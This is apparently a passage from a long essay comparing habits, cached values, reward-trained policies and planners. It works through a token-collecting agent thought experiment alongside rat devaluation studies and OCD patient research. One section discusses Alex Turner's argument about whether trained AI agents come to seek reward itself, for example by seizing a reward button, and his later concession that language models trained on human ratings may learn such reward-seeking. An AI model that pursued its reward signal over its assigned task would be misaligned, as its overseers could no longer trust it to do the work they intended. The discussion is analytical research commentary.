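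*Habits without Values* shows that the model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and the effects of reward schedules. Some later evidence supports learning from action alone. Collingwood found that a model of this general kind fitted dopamine recordings from the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, better than models based on reward. It also best fitted the data from most participants in a human experiment on fast responses. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports modelling in which people's habits strengthened through repetition only. The lean rats with 24 minutes at each lever are harder to explain, because they had plenty of opportunity to repeat their presses. Some further factor, perhaps the alternation between levers, must have kept the habit from taking over.

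### Sequences that run as one unit

A planner can also fail to respond to a change if it plans in large steps. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) starts from the fact that evaluating every step of a long plan takes a lot of computation. With practice, actions that regularly follow one another join into a single unit. The planner then compares whole units by their final payoff, without examining the steps inside them. If an outcome within the unit loses its value while the agent is elsewhere, the planner's estimate of the unit's value stays the same.

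The token agent might treat going left, taking the token, handing it over and collecting the prize as a single unit with a stored reward of 8. The right door gives a reward of 1. The agent plans correctly with these figures and goes left, because it no longer evaluates the steps within the unit and so doesn't take into account that the exchange has closed. If the reward behind the right door rose to 9, the agent would switch immediately.

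A sequence of actions learned as a unit also runs to its end once it has started. Dezfouli and colleagues describe a monkey that had learned a sequence of button presses and finished it even when the reward arrived partway through. They also quote a person who meant to take off only his shoes and took off his socks as well.

One experiment tested whether people carry out two actions as a single unit. Fifteen people played 270 rounds of a two-stage game. Each first choice usually led to a particular slot machine, but in about 30 percent of rounds it led to the other one. The player then pulled one of two arms, whose chances of paying out changed over time. First choices followed the current worth of the machines, so they were goal-directed. But after a round that paid out, players who repeated their first choice also tended to pull the same arm again, even when they landed at a different machine,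 where the best arm was unrelated to the best arm at the previous one. Players did not repeat the arm after a different first choice, so they had not simply come to like that arm. They seem to have chosen both moves at the start of the round.

The theory predicts that behavior will be insensitive to devaluation only when the devalued outcome falls inside the sequence. An agent acting on cached values should be insensitive wherever the outcome falls. Dezfouli and colleagues also report that rats' overtrained pressing became sensitive to devaluation again during a long test without food, presumably because the sequence broke up into single actions. A habit strengthened by every press would not become sensitive again in this way unless the value system had first gained control.

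### Failed attempts in people

The experiments with rats led researchers to expect that people would form habits in the laboratory if they practised long enough. De Wit and colleagues tried to induce habits this way in five experiments, published in 2018, but longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. Other groups have reported similar results.

Group averages may hide habitual responding. Watson and colleagues describe a study with food rewards in which about a third of participants responded less for the devalued food, while about two thirds responded roughly equally for both foods. The group as a whole still showed a significant difference, so a researcher looking only at the average would have called everyone goal-directed.

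Another explanation is that people in a laboratory plan so readily that their habits don't show. Luque and colleagues found that people trained over several days became slower to respond correctly to devalued stimuli, as if they had to suppress an impulse first. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, participants learned which key went with which symbol, and then some of the pairings changed. Those with several days of practice pressed the old keys by mistake more often, mainly when they had less than 600 milliseconds to respond.

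Oh and Collins tried to produce the effect in a single session without forcing people to hurry. Students learned which key to press at each location in a maze, with 200 or 600 trials of practice. They then learned a second version, signalled by a different colour, in which two of the keys were swapped. Finally, they switched back and forth between the versions. The index of habit measured how much more often people gave the old version's answer in the new one than the reverse. For responses made between half a second and one second, the index was 0.17 higher in the 600-trial group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. By the last half-second of a three-second window, the groups no longer differed reliably.

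This result is weaker than it looks, because Oh and Collins excluded 70 of the 143 students who remained after an initial screening, mostly for inattention or for gaming the task. Most of the difference also came from the well-practised group making fewer errors in the old version. Its extra slips in the new version, which a strong habit would produce, were not statistically significant. The experiment changed which key was correct but not the value of the reward, so it is not a devaluation test. Oh and Collins explain the behaviour by a mixture of policies learned from reward, and suggest that what looks like habit may be the deliberate use of an overtrained policy.

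### Whether a habit is more than missing control

Critics object that a devaluation test defines habit by the absence of a response to devaluation. Persistence may have another cause, as with the people who worked for worthless coins. A rat may be confused, or it may be trying things out because the pellets have stopped. Watson and colleagues add that a finding of habit depends on seeing no difference between groups, and differences often fail to show up in small, noisy studies. Pressing also declines during the test, so averaging over a long test makes it easier to miss a difference that was present at the start.

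The best evidence that habit is more than the absence of goal-directed control comes from brain lesions. When researchers disable the dorsomedial striatum in rodents, goal-directed lever pressing becomes insensitive to devaluation, so the animals keep pressing after the reward has lost its value. A critic could put this down to broken planning. But when researchers disable the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, habitual pressing becomes sensitive to devaluation again, which should not happen if habit were only the absence of goal-directed control. Gremel and Costa also trained mice to press the same lever for the same pellet in two contexts. The mice pressed habitually in one and for the goal in the other, which confusion about the lever can't easily explain.

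Other researchers look for positive signs of habit. A reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a study of patients, lists fast execution, unvarying movement and the joining of actions into chunks. Watson and colleagues also doubt that every agent is either habitual or goal-directed, since an animal may switch between the two from one press to the next and average out somewhere in between.

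Researchers who agree that habits exist still disagree about what they are. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out a rival account in which people learn from rewards and punishments how much each action is worth in the long run, then compare these cached values and pick the best action. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that such learning depends entirely on reward and so can't explain a habit's independence from outcomes. A dog that got a treat each time it obeyed may still obey when no treat comes, but it learned to obey because of the treats. Miller and colleagues also note that signals for values learned by planning and by trial and error appear in largely overlapping brain regions, while habit and goal-directed control depend on separate ones.

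This evidence favours treating habits and cached values as distinct, but it doesn't establish the model in *Habits without Values*. Watson and colleagues found no direct experimental support for that model. Receiving useless tokens lowers a cached value, just as it lowers a reward-trained preference, so anyone who mistakes a habit for a cached value will expect the agent to stop pursuing the tokens after finding them useless.

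### Policies trained by reward

Designers of artificial agents rarely give them a rule that strengthens whatever they do. Many train a policy directly on reward with policy-gradient methods. The policy π is a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, and it gives the probability of each action a in a situation s. The agent acts and collects a reward R, and the training program then changes the parameters:

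θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward, and the last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. With enough repetitions, the network learns to respond to the sight of the two doors by going left.

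Reward affects the policy only through this update. The trained policy turns a situation into action probabilities and does not need to receive or predict a reward to do so. If the designers freeze the parameters and the exchange then closes, the agent will keep going left for as long as the doors look the same to it.

Continued training can be slow to correct this. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of going left, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training has brought p to 0.99, so θ is about 4.6. When the agent goes left, the last factor in the update is 1 − p, or 0.01. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of 8, the first useless token lowers θ by only 0.008. If the baseline falls by a tenth each round and the agent never tries the right-hand door, all the useless tokens together lower θ by about 0.08. By then the baseline is near zero, so further useless tokens barely change θ, and the agent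 still goes left about 99 percent of the time.

Only visits to the right door can move θ much further, and at first the agent goes there in about one round in a hundred. On average θ falls by α × p × (1 − p) per round, so the agent takes roughly a thousand rounds to become as likely to go right as left. The actor's preference in the earlier example fell quickly because its update had no such factor. A policy that has become nearly certain can therefore persist as long as a habit, although every useless token weakens it slightly.

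### What reward leaves behind

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, draws on these methods to argue more broadly that reward is generally not what a trained agent wants. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward.

Turner gives the example of an AI that a person trains to put trash in a can by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. While the AI works, its computations concern trash, so the rewards strengthen ways of recognising and moving trash. If it later learns that the button delivers reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably skips the task to get the reward, rather than completing the task and getting none. He doesn't expect reward to be the main thing that trained agents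 pursue.

Turner argues that training can favour agents that collect a lot of reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution favoured animals that spread their genes without producing animals that aim to spread them. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Some mathematical results guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything, which for a person would include taking every addictive drug.

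Turner concedes that an agent that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. He grants that some people do value reward for its own sake, and expects that capable agents will have some weaker desires concerning reward. He also limits his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, though he expects similar conclusions to hold elsewhere.

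Turner is right that reward is only a multiplier in the update equation, and that nothing in the equation makes the policy represent reward. But the equation also allows for an agent that wants reward, because it strengthens whatever produced the action, including any thoughts about earning reward. Turner's prediction therefore depends on such thoughts being rare when training begins. That was plausible for a network that starts with random parameters. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had not understood how a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text could have such thoughts from the start, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce them. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

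The same reasoning limits what we can conclude about the token agent from its training. While the exchange is open, a network that maps the doors to "left", one that seeks tokens, and one that predicts prizes and plans for them all make the same choices and earn the same rewards. Policy-gradient training can produce any of these, so it doesn't guarantee a stored policy in the strict sense. A large network may predict outcomes internally, even though its designers never asked for predictions.

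Turner's trash-collecting AI is closer to an agent with a terminal goal than to one with a habit. He expects it to steer toward a future in which the trash has been put away, and to leave the button alone because pressing it would change what it pursues. If its designers stopped rewarding it, such an AI would keep clearing trash until further training changed it. If the can were different or the path were blocked, it would look for another way to clear the trash, which a mapping from familiar sights to practised movements could not do.

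## Cached value estimates

An agent can compare the two doors in every round and still go left if its value estimates are out of date. It has learned that the left door is worth 8 and the right door 1, so it looks up both numbers and picks the higher one. The 8 was correct until the exchange closed, and the agent has not yet revised it.

### Why agents store values

Storing value estimates saves computation. An agent with ten options at each of six steps has a million routes to compare, but if it has a stored value for each option at the first step, it only has to look up ten numbers. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, point out that such a number doesn't record what the reward is or how the agent gets it. An agent that has only a stored value of 8 for the left door can't connect the door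 to a prize or an exchange, so it can't work out that closing the exchange affects the door's value.

*Predictive representations*, a 2024 review, describes a general tradeoff in which caching makes choice efficient but lets an agent answer only certain questions accurately. The token agent can look up what the left door has been worth, but not what it would be worth if the exchange closed. Kool, Cushman and Gershman make the same contrast with routes in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Someone planning from a map can cross out a blocked road and keep the rest of the map, while someone relying on cached values has to relearn them through experience.

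Yudkowsky, who wants agents to discard such a shortcut when it fails, gives a further example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who needs her car to buy chocolate won't rip off its door with a steam shovel to get in, because a wrecked car won't take her to the shop. He thinks people forget this when they discuss goals in the abstract. They suppose that anyone who calls B good because it leads to C must keep seeking B even when it doesn't lead to C, or that an agent aiming only to spread its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. Yet people open car doors when they need to get in, without valuing it for its own sake or doing it all day.

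The argument is right about what a planner with unlimited time should do, but it is less useful to an agent that stores values because it lacks the time to calculate them. Noticing that a stored value is wrong takes some of the calculation that storing it was meant to save. The steam shovel is easy to reject because it is so odd, but the left door looks the same after the exchange closes as it did before. The agent needs experience to correct the stored value, or some rule for when to distrust it.

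### How quickly a stale estimate fades

Suppose the agent always takes the door with the higher estimate and has a learning rate of 0.1, meaning that each new result moves an estimate a tenth of the way toward what the agent has just observed. The simplest method is to wait until the round is over and then update the left door toward what the round earned. That is now 0, so each round leaves nine tenths of the old estimate. After n rounds the left door's value is

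8 × 0.9ⁿ.

The cached value is 2.8 after ten rounds, 1.08 after nineteen and 0.97 after twenty, so the agent takes twenty useless tokens before it switches to the right door. Doubling the prize to 16 would add only seven rounds. The learning rate matters more. At 0.5 the agent would switch after four rounds, but an agent that learns this quickly also overreacts to chance variation in rewards.

Many programs update each estimate before the round ends, moving it toward the estimate for whatever comes next, which lets them learn during long tasks. Daw and colleagues call this bootstrapping. With this method, the token agent has two stored values, one for taking the left door and one for holding a token, and both start at 8.

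In the first round after the closure, the agent goes left and gets a token. It still values a token at 8, as expected, so its estimate for the door doesn't change. At the exchange it gets nothing, and the value of holding a token falls to 7.2. In the second round, the door's estimate moves a tenth of the way from 8 toward 7.2, to 7.92, and the token's falls to 6.48. After n rounds the token is worth 8 × 0.9ⁿ to the agent, and the left door is worth

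8 × 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9).

The door's estimate falls to 5.9 after ten rounds, 3.1 after twenty, 1.06 after thirty-four and 0.98 after thirty-five, so the agent takes thirty-five useless tokens before switching. Switching takes longer in longer chains. If a token bought a voucher and the voucher bought the prize, and the voucher counter closed, the agent would need forty-nine rounds. In a large neural network, one set of parameters produces all the estimates, so the speed of correction also depends on how a change to one estimate affects the others. Experimenters have studied this by changing the reward in one place.

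The agent may also learn away from the doors that the exchange no longer works. Suppose an experimenter gives it tokens in another building, and it tries and fails to exchange them there until it values a token at almost nothing. Its estimate for the left door is still 8, because the update rule changes only the estimates for states and actions the agent has just experienced. When it returns to the doors, it goes left, and it takes about twenty more rounds to stop.

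This agent will behave inconsistently. If it uses its stored value for holding a token to choose between a token and a payment worth 0.5, it takes the payment. At the doors, however, it gives up a payment worth 1 to fetch a token. An agent that wanted tokens for their own sake would have no reason to treat the two choices so differently.

The experimenter has in effect run the first two steps of a devaluation test. If the agent then visits the doors without seeing the results, its cached values don't change, and it will keep going left for as long as the test lasts.

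Replaying old experience can correct the door's estimate without further losses. The agent keeps a record that going left gave it a token, and while idle it updates the left door from that record as if it had just gone there. Once it values a token at almost nothing, about twenty replays lower the door's estimate as much as twenty real rounds would. But if its memory also contains successful swaps from before the closure, replaying them pushes the token's value back toward 8. If old swaps make up a quarter of the replayed visits to the exchange, the token's value will hover around 2, and the agent will keep going left.

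### Choosing between a planner and a cache

Rats and people seem able both to plan and to store values, so their brains need some way to choose when the two disagree. Daw and colleagues propose that the more certain estimate controls the action.

Their model contains two systems, a planner and a cache. The planner learns a map of the task, which records what state follows each action and how likely each final state is to bring reward. To choose, it searches the map step by step. A long search takes time and memory, so the brain has to approximate, and the model represents this by adding noise at every step of the search. The cache only looks up a stored value, which adds almost no noise, but it uses experience less efficiently because information about rewards spreads back through its estimates one step at a time. Each system also tracks how uncertain its estimates are. For every action,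 the model uses the value from the more certain system, and it chooses actions with higher values more often.

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food magazine, where the pellet arrives. Early in training, the planner's estimates were more certain for both actions, because it could apply each new experience to all of its estimates at once. More training made both systems' estimates more certain, but only up to a point, because the model gradually discounted old observations in case the task had changed. The cache's estimate eventually became the more certain one for the lever press, which is further from the food and takes an extra step of search. The planner's estimate remained more certain for entering the magazine. So when the simulated food lost its value, pressing fell after moderate training but not after extensive training.

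In a version with two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience had to cover more states. This hurt the cache more than the planner, so the planner stayed in control of the lever press too. The result fits the finding that rats stayed goal-directed when they could choose between two levers, but it fits the 2025 study of reward rates less well. In that study's first experiment, rats on the rich schedule also had two levers and two foods, but they kept pressing for the food they had come to avoid.

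The extra step of search may also explain why Balleine and colleagues' rats cut back on the action next to the sucrose before the one further away. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on distance is thin. In the main experiment they rely on, the difference was significant only across several groups of animals taken together, and few others have published results on overtrained magazine entry.

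Daw and colleagues also reinterpret the finding that rats may need to taste a food again before they stop working for it. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system needs the taste to learn the food's new value. They suggest instead that the taste confirms the planner's existing estimate, reducing its uncertainty enough for it to take over from the cache. They predict that a rat whose caching system has been disabled by a lesion should work less for the food without a second taste, whereas the usual explanation predicts that it would still need one.

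An agent built this way can keep taking the left door even after it learns that the exchange has closed. The planner now values the left door at 0, but the cache still values it at 8. The news does not make the cache less certain, because that certainty comes from the many rounds in which taking the door was rewarded. If the cache was the more certain system, the agent goes left despite having worked out that it shouldn't. Daw and colleagues stress that both systems pursue the same ends, whereas in some other accounts an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. On their view, the agent persists because it uses a rule that usually picks the more accurate estimate. They predict that unexpected changes in a task will favour the planner, so an agent used to exchanges opening and closing should be less likely to make this mistake.

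If cached values cause persistence in people, those who learn most from reward should persist most. Gillan and colleagues found no sign of this in either of their coin experiments. How much players planned predicted whether they would stop, but how strongly they repeated rewarded choices did not.

This is some evidence against the idea that cached values drive the persistence, but it doesn't refute a competition between planning and reward learning, which depends on their relative strength. When Gillan and colleagues fitted a model with both systems, players who gave more weight to planning relative to reward learning were more sensitive to devaluation. A habit that grows through repetition alone isn't clearly a better explanation, because the fitted tendency to repeat earlier choices was also unrelated to who persisted in the first experiment. The players who persisted differed from the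 others mainly in planning less, which leaves open what drove their choices when they weren't planning.

Kool and colleagues propose that the choice between systems depends on mental effort as well as accuracy, so the brain plans when the extra reward is worth the effort. In one experiment they describe, people played a similar two-stage game while sometimes holding two numbers in memory, and on those trials they showed almost no sign of planning. People also tend to avoid mental effort unless they are paid for it. Someone who persists because planning isn't worth the effort should start planning when the stakes rise, whereas if only certainty mattered, higher stakes alone should make no difference. The usual two-stage game is a poor test of this prediction, because in simulations by Kool and colleagues, planning earned no more in it than relying on cached values.

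The brain may also have no separate arbiter that chooses between the systems. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, point out that the evidence for one is limited. In their model, preferences for the options build up over time until one reaches a threshold. Habits give a familiar action a head start, while goals determine how fast each preference grows. Simulations reproduced the main devaluation results without an arbiter. But habits in the model depend on how often the agent has chosen an action, not on reward, so the model's success is not evidence that people act on stale value estimates.

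### Storing where actions lead

An agent can also store predictions about what will happen and leave the worth of those events to be looked up separately. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this idea, known as the successor representation. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. It also stores how much reward each state brings. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets out, the value of a state s is then

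V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all states s′,

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, usually with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there.

Ignoring the discount, the agent expects the left door to lead to one visit to the token and one to the prize. The token has a reward of 0 and the prize a reward of 8, so the door is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 8. The agent calculates this with two multiplications and an addition, without searching through the steps in between.

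Suppose the agent learns, while in another building, that the prize has become worthless, and changes R for the prize from 8 to 0. The next time it reaches the doors, it values the left door at 0 and goes right. *Reward Bases* makes the general point that an agent with stored successor predictions can recompute all its values at once after any change in reward.

If the exchange closes, the agent does much worse. The prize is still worth 8, so R is correct, but the agent's stored prediction that the left door leads to the prize is out of date. If the agent learns in another building that a token no longer leads to the prize, it corrects its prediction for holding a token but not its prediction for the left door, which it still values at 8. If it learns its predictions by bootstrapping, with a learning rate of 0.1, the expected number of prizes after going left falls as 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9), and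 the agent again takes thirty-five useless tokens before it switches.

*A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* describes a method in which the agent spreads each surprise over all the states it had predicted. After a fruitless visit to the exchange, the agent would lower its estimates of both the prize and the token. It would probably stop going left sooner, but it would also undervalue a prize offered to it directly.

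An agent that uses successor predictions can also give up a means too soon, because those predictions depend on what it usually does later. Suppose the exchange had always offered a toy worth 5 as an alternative to the prize, but the agent had never chosen it. If the prize becomes worthless, the agent values the left door at 0 because it predicts that it won't choose the toy. It takes the payment of 1 on the right, although it could still exchange a token for the toy.

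Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people adapt to changed rewards more readily than to changed routes. In the first experiment, 58 people played twenty short games. They watched sequences of three states, the last of which brought a reward, and rated which starting state led to more reward. Then they saw only the last two states of each sequence. In some games the two final states had swapped rewards. In others the rewards stayed the same, but each middle state now led to the other final state. Other games had no change. Both kinds of swap changed the value of the starting states equally. The participants then rated the starting states again, without having revisited them since the change.

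An agent relying only on cached values would not adjust in either case, and a planner would adjust equally to both. The participants adjusted more when the rewards had swapped than when the routes had. They still adjusted more when the routes had changed than when nothing had, which an agent using only successor predictions would not do. Momennejad and colleagues therefore explain the results by a mixture of successor predictions and planning. People also took longest to answer after the routes had changed, which is consistent with some of them planning afresh. In the second experiment, people chose their way through rooms in a castle and again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

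A planner would show the same pattern if it learned about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a follow-up that used a similar task, simulated such a planner for comparison. Momennejad and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since their participants reached the learning target no sooner for changed rewards than for changed routes. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed people learn successor predictions by bootstrapping, but that the method remains unknown. The thirty-five rounds calculated here may therefore not apply to people.

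The successor representation also makes passing a devaluation test weaker evidence of planning. Adams and Dickinson's rats may have pressed less because they searched ahead, or because they had stored a prediction that pressing leads to pellets and looked up what pellets were now worth. Momennejad and colleagues point out that most evidence for planning in the brain has this problem, including evidence from two-stage games like the one Gillan and colleagues used. Changing where an action leads, as closing the exchange does, is a better test of planning than making the prize worthless.

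### Planners that use cached values

Daw and colleagues kept the planner and the cache separate to simplify their model. They note that reinforcement-learning programs often combine the two, searching a few steps ahead and using stored values for everything beyond. Similarly, chess programs look several moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a stored rule.

This combination makes it hardest to identify a terminal goal from behaviour. Suppose the token agent has an accurate map of how to get tokens, but its search stops when it reaches a token, which it scores at a stored value of 8. After the exchange closes, the agent is offered the button that gives two tokens. It works out that a press is worth 16 and presses the button. It also leaves the left door as soon as it learns that the door gives blank discs. A habit could not produce either response, but an agent that wants tokens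 for their own sake would respond the same way.

The agent will even pay to protect its supply of tokens. Suppose again that the left door will lock for good unless the agent buys a key, and ten rounds remain. The agent estimates that going left is worth 7 more than going right in every round, so it will pay up to 70 for the key. The agent with a terminal reward of 2 for each token would pay only 10. How hard an agent works for a useless means is therefore a poor guide to whether it values that means for its own sake.

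Animals seem to do something like this. They will learn to work for a cue that has come before a reward, such as a light or a sound. Daw and colleagues, citing *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005), report that animals can learn a new response for such a cue even after the reward has lost its value. The response was new, so it was not an old habit. An animal that looked ahead to the reward, or combined successor predictions with the reward's current value, should not have learned it. Daw and colleagues conclude that the animals had at least cached the value of the cue, and suggest that a planner might work out what the new response produces and then rely on that cached value. The animals may instead have come to want the cue for its own sake, since the cue would then also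 keep its value when the reward lost its own.

In the token agent, experience at the exchange can separate the two explanations. Each time the agent fails to swap a token, the stored value of a token falls by a tenth. After twenty failures it is below 1, and the agent prefers the right door. All its plans for getting tokens use the same stored value, so it also stops pursuing the key, without separately learning that keys are useless. The button gives two tokens, so the agent needs twenty-seven failed swaps before it prefers the right door to the button. An agent with a terminal reward of 2 for each token would keep pursuing tokens in all these ways. The stored value falls only when the agent tries to spend its tokens, so an agent that merely collected them would not correct it.

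The four kinds of agent in this section differ in what they can learn away from the doors. The table shows the value each assigns to the left door after it has fully learned one of two facts in another building but before it goes left again.

| Agent | The prize is now worthless | A token no longer buys the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value for each door | 8 | 8 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 8 |
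| Planner that looks up a stored value for the token | 8 | 0 |
| Planner that searches all the way to the prize | 0 | 0 |

The successor agent misses a change in the route because it has stored where the left door leads. The planner that stops at the token would notice that change, since it works out where the door leads, but it misses a change in the prize because it has stored the token's value. If the planner searched one step further, it would notice both changes, because it would look at the exchange and the prize instead of relying on the stored 8.

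The planner with a stored value for tokens will never correct it if its designers switch off learning, however many swaps fail. It will seek tokens indefinitely, like a planner whose reward function gives 8 for each token and nothing for the prize. The two differ only in how they got the value of 8 and in what would happen if learning resumed. Yudkowsky's distinction between instrumental and terminal value relies on instrumental value changing with the agent's beliefs, and an observer won't see that change in an agent that can't revise its stored value.

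## Tests that tell the readings apart

An agent that keeps taking the left door may not know that tokens have become useless. Experimenters should rule this out first, because a planner that hasn't learned of the change behaves much like an agent with a terminal goal. It will look for tokens in a new building, press a button that gives them and buy the key to the left door, because it still expects to swap tokens for prizes.

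To stop choosing the left door, the agent needs to know that the door gives tokens and that tokens no longer buy the prize. If it has learned only that left is the correct choice, news about tokens can't affect what it does.

To check whether the agent knows the exchange has closed, the experimenter can give it a token that it must spend, either at the exchange or at a stall that pays 0.5 for it. The agent loses the token either way, so wanting tokens for their own sake shouldn't affect its choice, and an agent that knows about the closure will go to the stall. One that goes to the exchange may not know about the closure, or may be using an old value estimate for the exchange. Offering a choice between a token and a payment of 0.5 is a worse check, because an agent that wants tokens for their own sake will take the token whatever it knows. To check whether the agent knows which door gives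 tokens, the experimenter can pay it for pointing to that door.

Gillan and colleagues took a similar precaution in their coin experiment by requiring people to answer seven questions about the game correctly before they could start.

### Patients who knew the response but not the outcome

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat acts such as washing their hands, often while recognising that the acts are excessive. In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011), Gillan and colleagues compared 21 patients with 30 healthy people to test whether the patients rely too much on habit.

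In each of 72 training rounds, participants saw a closed box with a fruit pictured on the front and pressed a left or right key. The correct key opened the box, revealed a fruit inside and earned points. Patients chose correctly 72 percent of the time and healthy participants 77 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experimenters then made some of the fruits worthless and ran two tests without feedback. In one, participants saw two open boxes, with a cross through the worthless fruit, and had to press the key that had earned the other fruit. Healthy participants scored 72 percent and patients 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although both groups took more than four seconds per choice on average. In the other test, closed boxes appeared for one second each, and participants had to press only for those with a valuable fruit inside. Twenty people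 from each group took this test. Both groups pressed about equally often for valuable fruits, but patients pressed for 64 percent of the worthless ones, against 40 percent for healthy participants.

On a questionnaire, patients knew which key went with which picture about as well as healthy participants did, but they scored 0.78 out of 2 on which fruit was inside the box, compared with 1.43 for the healthy group. Patients who knew less about the fruits also distinguished less between valuable and worthless ones. So some of them may have kept pressing because they didn't know that the box in front of them held a worthless fruit.

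The researchers concluded that patients rely on habits because their goal-directed control is weak, and said their data did not show exaggerated habit formation. They could not rule out an effect of medication, which 19 of the 21 patients were taking.

Remarks by one patient, called Mr. J, suggest another explanation. He found the timed test too fast and said he "just focused on getting the buttons right". He seems to have deliberately replaced the experimenters' goal with an easier one. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* raises the general problem that people have several goals at once, some implicit, so an experimenter may devalue one and leave the others in place.

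Researchers have explained results like these in two ways. Patients may have weak goal-directed control, which lets ordinary habits take over, or they may form unusually strong habits that override normal goals. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) describes later experiments that bear on both explanations. In one, patients chose between wheels that showed possible winnings and their odds. The same combinations never recurred, so no habit could form. Patients still gave less weight than healthy people to the regret they might feel, and anticipating regret requires comparing possible outcomes. This result favours weak goal-directed control.

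In another experiment, participants learned to avoid shocks to either wrist by pressing pedals, and after long practice the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist. *Failure Modes of the Will*, a commentary on this research, reports that the patients were more than four times as likely as healthy participants to keep responding to the warning for that wrist. They understood the change as well as the healthy participants did, and before the long practice they had adjusted to such changes normally. This fits excess habit better, and it shows that patients can persist even when they understand the change. Adolescent patients in *Impaired cognitive plasticity and goal-directed control in adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* also knew about as much as healthy participants but adjusted less well to devaluation.

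Brain imaging has not shown which account is correct. In *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, patients' excessive habits were associated with unusually high activity in the caudate nucleus, a region that supports goal-directed behaviour. The activity could reflect a faulty goal system or a failed effort to overcome the habit. Both accounts may also be right, since *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review, suggests that weak goal-directed control permits greater reliance on habit.

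After the shock experiment, some patients said they had kept pressing because they thought they could still get a shock. Moments earlier, they had rated a shock as very unlikely. To find out what an agent believes, an experimenter should therefore ask it to predict what will happen, rather than rely on its later explanation of why it acted.

Patients might also persist because of what they want. *From Thought to Action* describes a proposal that they overvalue the outcomes of their compulsions and have an overactive goal system. According to the commentary, maladaptive goals are hard to reconcile with patients' intact understanding. This is a good objection to the idea that patients press the pedal because they expect a shock, but a patient could still want to have pressed it regardless of what it prevents. To test for that desire, an experimenter would have to change something other than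 the patient's beliefs about shocks.

### Predictions for the token agent

The predictions below cover five agents: a planner that doesn't know the exchange has closed, a planner with a terminal reward of 2 for each token, one with a habit that grows through repetition, one with a stored policy trained by reward, and one with cached values for taking the left door and for holding a token. Most of the predictions follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

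Suppose each agent keeps choosing, sees what its tokens bring and can learn from the results. If the exchange never used to fail, the ignorant planner learns of the closure from one failed swap. If an open exchange fails one time in ten, and the planner starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that it has closed for good, one failure raises this to 9 percent, two to 50 percent and three to 91 percent. A token is worth 7.2 on average when the exchange is open, so after three failures the left door is worth about 0.65 and the planner goes right. By the earlier calculations, an agent with cached values needs twenty or thirty-five useless tokens before switching, and a reward-trained policy needs from about twenty rounds to a thousand. A habit that grows through repetition gets stronger with each useless token, and the agent with the terminal reward never stops.

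The experimenter can learn more by measuring, as the useless tokens accumulate, how much the right door must pay before the agent switches. Consider an agent that learns cached values but also receives a terminal reward of 2 for each token. After n useless tokens it values the left door at

2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ,

which falls from 10 to about 3 after twenty. At first this looks like an ordinary stale estimate, but it settles at 2 instead of 0. The level at which the price settles is therefore better evidence of a terminal goal than the speed at which it falls.

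In the next test, the left door is locked and a new button gives a token. The ignorant planner and the planner with the terminal goal press the button as soon as they understand what it does. A habit of going left doesn't cover pressing a button, and neither does a policy trained only at the doors.

An agent with cached values can learn to press the button by accident. Each press moves its estimate for the button a tenth of the way from its current value toward the value of a token, which starts at 8 and falls by a tenth with each failed swap. After two chance presses, the estimate rises from 0 to 1.44, more than the payment of 1. It peaks at about 3.1 after nine or ten presses and drops below 1 after thirty-two. The agent has then learned a new way to get something useless, without planning and without wanting it for its own sake. Persistence by a new route is therefore good evidence against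 a habit, but the experimenter also has to see whether it lasts.

Moving the agent to another building and putting the tokens behind a curtain there removes the cue that a habit needs. Both planners will still look for the tokens. The stored policy and the cached value for the left door help the agent find them only if the new building resembles the old one.

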